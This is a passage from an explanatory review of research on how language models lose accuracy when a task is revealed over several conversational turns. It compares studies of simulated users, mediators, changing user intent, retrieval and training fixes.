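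That average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose 22.3 points on Actions but fell 13.3 on Code. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell 14.9 points, while the other four models' scores rose. On the pass/fail tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Earlier replies can contain useful drafts as well as wrong assumptions.

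Li and colleagues also controlled for length. In 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short version. This result, measured by the task score itself, agrees with Huang and colleagues that content matters apart from length.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than FULL. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score, though most individual replacements changed nothing. The 63.7% somewhat overstates the benefit of replacing replies, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and the researchers had picked conversations with bad outcomes, which would often improve on a second try anyway. When they retested 60 of the largest effects, only 43 came out in the same direction all three times.

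These edits show that a model's earlier replies can cause later failures, but on average they leave most of the gap unexplained. After the edit, the model has all the user's messages and none of its own mistakes, yet it still does much worse than in FULL. The edit itself may lower performance, because the user's messages were responses to the original replies, and a message such as "yes, per hour" makes little sense without the question it answers. Li and colleagues also have no CONCAT condition, so rewording may account for part of their gap. The model may also misunderstand what a terse user means.

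### Newer models

Laban has since tested models from GPT-5 onward on the same six tasks. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on the Python task. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new test as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the 39% is relative to FULL. The 2025 drop relative to CONCAT was about 36%.

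Li and colleagues compared old and new models under the same setup. The gap between FULL and SHARDED was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is 29% smaller than GPT-4o's but still substantial. Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score but not the smallest gap, so a better score on complete instructions doesn't guarantee a smaller drop on sharded ones.

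The gaps Li and colleagues found aren't comparable with those from the original 2025 experiment. GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original and only 19 in theirs, even though they scored the final answer, which should widen the gap. They also ran the models at temperature 0 and normalized the scores. Comparing GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.7-point loss with GPT-4o's original 28 would therefore make the progress look much greater than it was.

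The Decoder reports that Laban expects larger losses when users change their minds partway through a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests such conversations with models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The user may add details, revise them or switch to a different request. Most scores were lower than in the single-turn version, by up to roughly 30% for DeepSeek V3.2 on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, the losses grew as the researchers combined more kinds of change. Because the tasks differ from Laban's, these results don't settle whether revising details does more harm than giving them late.

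## Limits of the simulated user and the tasks

Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of how models behave with real people. Their simulated user always states the overall goal first and supplies every necessary detail by the end, and every task has a known answer. Real users misunderstand terms, give up in frustration, or ask for things no model can deliver. The experiment uses only English text, and its tasks are all analytical, so the results may not apply to open-ended work such as creative writing.

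Laban and colleagues argue that these simplifications make the test easy, so models probably get lost more often in real conversations. The simulated user does help the model by having a clear goal and disclosing all the information. But it also gives one small detail at a time, which the researchers call potentially adversarial, and it rarely objects to a wrong assumption. A person who asked about Andrew's cinnamon rolls and got a calorie count for a raspberry mille-feuille would probably point out that there was no mille-feuille. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence from more realistic users.

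### A simulator trained on real users

Developers train chatbots to write complete, cooperative text, and chatbots keep this habit when they play a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead started from a version of Llama-3-8B without chatbot training and trained it on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted, the model learned to predict the user's next message, or that the user would leave.

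The result, UserLM-8b, imitates users better than a prompted chatbot does. In one test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and asked the user for it. UserLM-8b stayed in the role of the user 94% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user in the original experiment, and 39% for GPT-4o.

The researchers then had each simulator bring 65 math and Python tasks to GPT-4o, with ten conversations per task for UserLM-8b:

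| | GPT-4o-mini as user | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats required information (%) | 31.8 | 9.4 | 54.3 |
| Skips information that isn't required (%) | 10.9 | 14.6 | 37.7 |
| Adds demands of its own (%) | 9.5 | 1.1 | 43.8 |
| Range of conversation lengths (turns) | 3.7–5.7 | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |
| Score of GPT-4o as assistant | 73.2 | 74.6 | 57.4 |

The 17-point drop supports the claim that real users are harder, but some of it may not come from the assistant getting lost. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the original task, against 85–87% for the prompted simulators. It also invented demands. About a fifth of these were naming rules, such as that the function should be called "rabbit", and a function with the wrong name could fail the benchmark's tests even if it did what the user asked. Real users also leave things out and add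 things, but the original answer key is then no longer a fair way to grade the reply.

The 74.6 is also higher than GPT-4o's SHARDED average of about 65 on Code and Math in the original experiment. The 65 tasks are a different selection, so the 17 points can't simply be added to the original drop.

The choice of simulator can affect results even among ordinary chatbots. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

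### Is the passive user to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models fail because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. In their view, guessing early is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive replies. But when the simulated user adds another detail without correcting a wrong guess, the model takes this as agreement and builds on the guess.

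They express this as a formula, where C is the conversation so far, I is something the user might want and R is the reply:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over every possible I

The first factor is the ability to carry out a known request, and the second is the ability to work out the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second gets worse. Users leave out information, so the model falls back on what an average user would want, and a larger model only gets better at guessing what that is. For this reason, they think scaling can't fix the problem.

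This works for the early turns of a sharded conversation but not for the last one. By then the user has revealed every shard, and the high CONCAT scores show that the shards contain enough information. The formula also assumes that once the request is clear, the rest of the conversation has no effect on the reply. GPT-4o scored lower in RECAP than in CONCAT, which is evidence against that.

Models in the original data keep roughly 60% of their FULL score. Liu and colleagues also say that this figure hardly varies between models, but they mistakenly call it the relative loss.

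#### The mediator

Their experiment puts a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant answers that request. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed sharded conversations with single-turn prompts that succeeded on the same tasks and draws up a short list of rules. Liu and colleagues used five instructions per task for this and removed them from the test. These are the averages over Code, Database, Actions and Math, with five runs per instruction:

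| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SHARDED with mediator | Share of gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints a FULL average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The gains are large, especially on Actions, where all three models improved by at least 40 points. How the mediator puts the request together matters, because simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A plain summary of the conversation raised its average to 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised it to 56.5.

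But the mediator changes several things at once. The assistant gets one message instead of several and no longer sees its own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues similarly advise users to have a model gather all the requirements into one instruction and start a new conversation with it. The published example rules are also general reading instructions: keep the numbers the user gave, ignore the assistant's replies, put the facts in order and end with the question. They contain little about any particular user's habits. If a language model can rebuild the request from the transcript with rules like these, most of the information was already in the transcript, which counts against the claim that better training can't help.

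Liu and colleagues' criticism of the passive user is stronger. A user who objected to wrong assumptions might well prevent some failures, and the mediator experiment doesn't test this because its user is just as passive.

#### The order of the shards

Liu and colleagues also say that the original experiment revealed the shards in random order, which could make conversations confusing, for example by having the user change a quantity before introducing it. This appears to be a mistake, because Laban and colleagues explicitly rule out a random order. The adapted version of their prompt in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* also lets the simulator choose the order. The mistake may come from the verification step, which does shuffle the shards.

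The dispute does not matter much, because GPT-4o-mini still lost 33 points when Liu and colleagues put the shards into a logical order for their own experiment, compared with 36 on the same four tasks in the original study.

### Users who change their minds

Real users also revise what they asked for. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* tests this by making an existing benchmark task the last turn of a conversation and inventing the earlier turns. In those turns, the user may hold back a detail, give a different value first, or start with a related task before switching. Because the conversation ends with the original task, the benchmark's own checker can still score the final answer.

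On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0% when the user put everything in one message. It scored 96.0% when the user added late details twice, 97.0% with two revisions, 87.5% with two task switches, and 80.5% with two of each. Of the three changes, switching tasks lowered the score most, and the researchers found some evidence that models misread intent in this case. They asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, and it was right 98% of the time after two late details but only 82% after two switches.

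In another test, they restated the user's complete current request at every turn. On 100 database questions, this raised GPT-5.5's score under switching from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% in a single turn. With so few questions, the remaining 5-point gap can't be distinguished from chance.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* stays closer to the original design. It uses 414 of the 627 instructions, and the user may propose a change partway through a sharded conversation. In one example, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for $300 in total. The user then suggests buying two bags instead. The answer becomes $150 if the user accepts the change and remains $300 if the user drops it. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

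| What the user does | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Gives the whole task in one message | 91.7 |
| Reveals the task over several turns | 55.4 |
| Also asks two clarifying questions | 51.0 |
| Also proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9 |
| Also proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4 |

A rejected change lowered scores by 8 points, although it should make no difference. In about 60% of the errors that appeared only after a rejection, the reply contained the rejected content. The problem also occurs outside long conversations, since adding a rejected proposal to the single message lowered scores by 7.5 points. When the user proposed and rejected four changes in a row, scores for a group of four models fell by about 21 points.

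Scores fall further when users change their minds, as Laban expected. But most of the total loss comes from revealing the task over several turns, which lowers scores by 36 points by itself.

This is hard to reconcile with the 3 points GPT-5.5 lost on GSM8K when details came late. On the Math instructions here, which also come from GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95.2% to 76.7%. The sharded problems were chosen because they have several parts, and their conversations are often longer. The user in the other study also points out omissions with phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention", while the sharded user is terse and in a hurry. If that wording helps, Liu and colleagues are partly right about the user's role, but neither study tests the wording separately.

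The same model can give very different results even on overlapping instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna's average gap is about 30 points over the four tasks here, while Li and colleagues measured 13.7 over all six tasks, with normalized scores. A single number for how badly a model gets lost therefore means little unless the reader knows the simulator, tasks and scoring rule.

The Database scores are also somewhat suspect. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% in the plain multi-turn condition, although their scores differ considerably on other tasks. On Code, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 3 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Something the models share may be limiting their Database scores, perhaps user messages that leave the required output unclear. The original experiment's CONCAT scores can't be used to rule this out, because they don't depend on the simulator's wording.

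### When the model has to search

Wording matters even more when a model must look things up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* tests ten models and seven search methods on 750 questions whose answers require facts from several documents. At each turn, a search method uses the user's messages to find documents, and the model answers from those documents. The score, F1, measures word overlap with the correct answer.

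Scores fell by an average of 5.1 points from FULL to SHARDED, a relative loss of 11.7%. When the search used only the user's latest message, the loss was 16.3%. Both losses are much smaller than the original 39%, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison.

The CONCAT results here differ from those in the original experiment. The score for BM25, a standard keyword search, fell by 11.7 points from FULL to CONCAT, although both settings use a single turn. The share of the relevant documents that appeared in its top five results fell from 45.6% to 18.6%. A shard might describe a show as created by "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", and the extra conversational words can make a keyword search return irrelevant documents. From CONCAT to SHARDED, BM25 regained 5.2 points because it could search again at every turn.

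Three methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points from the new wording. Much of the measured loss for keyword search therefore depends on how GPT-4o-mini phrases a clue, and real users might phrase it in ways that are easier or harder to search for.

Better search doesn't remove the whole problem, because the models didn't always put together the evidence they had. When the researchers compared conversations in which the search had found every necessary document in both conditions, SHARDED still scored 11.6 points lower than FULL.

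These questions also break the original rule of order insensitivity for shards. Each clue may refer to an earlier one with a phrase like "that person", so the order is fixed. The method can evidently work without this rule, but the simulated user then can't choose the shard that best answers the assistant's question.

### Does training help beyond the benchmark?

*Found in Conversation* and Zheng and colleagues' MAIGO both achieved their large gains in sharded conversations through self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, is given the task in a form that is easy to solve. The copy in training, the student, is given the sharded conversation and learns to produce the teacher's answer. The teacher in *Found in Conversation* receives all the shards joined together, while the teacher in MAIGO receives the conversation without the assistant's earlier replies, plus the complete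 task when it is time to answer.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* adds a version for users who change their minds, in which the teacher sees whichever task is still in effect. The researchers trained four models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-4-26B, and tested them on instructions they hadn't trained on. In plain sharded conversations without any proposed changes, the averages over the four models were:

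| Task | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 48.8 | 73.6 |
| Database | 35.8 | 52.1 |
| Math | 54.4 | 66.0 |
| Code | 45.5 | 46.0 |

The benefit of training depends heavily on the task, and performance on Code barely improved. Training on a type of conversation also didn't always improve accuracy on it. The training data included rejected changes, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Math problems with a rejected change fell from 37.9% to 23.3% after training. The trained models still led by about 10 points on average when the researchers added up to four extra rounds of clarification or rejected changes.

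With about 100 instructions per task, one pass/fail score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Llama-3.1-8B's 27-point gain in *Found in Conversation* is too large for chance to explain. But results on a small sample of grade-school math problems are weak evidence of how a model would handle a legal question or a travel plan, even if the experiment is repeated many times.

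The training and test instructions in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* also come mostly from the same benchmarks, and its simulated user follows much the same rules in training and testing. The trained models may have learned to handle changing requirements in general, or just how this particular user talks. A test with UserLM-8b, or with people, on tasks from other sources would help show which.

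*Found in Conversation* has a further problem with less orderly users. Its model learns to wait until the last turn to answer, which in the simulation always completes the instruction. A real user might never mention that Jay's snowballs melt, and a model that kept waiting would be no more useful than one that immediately answered "3 hours".
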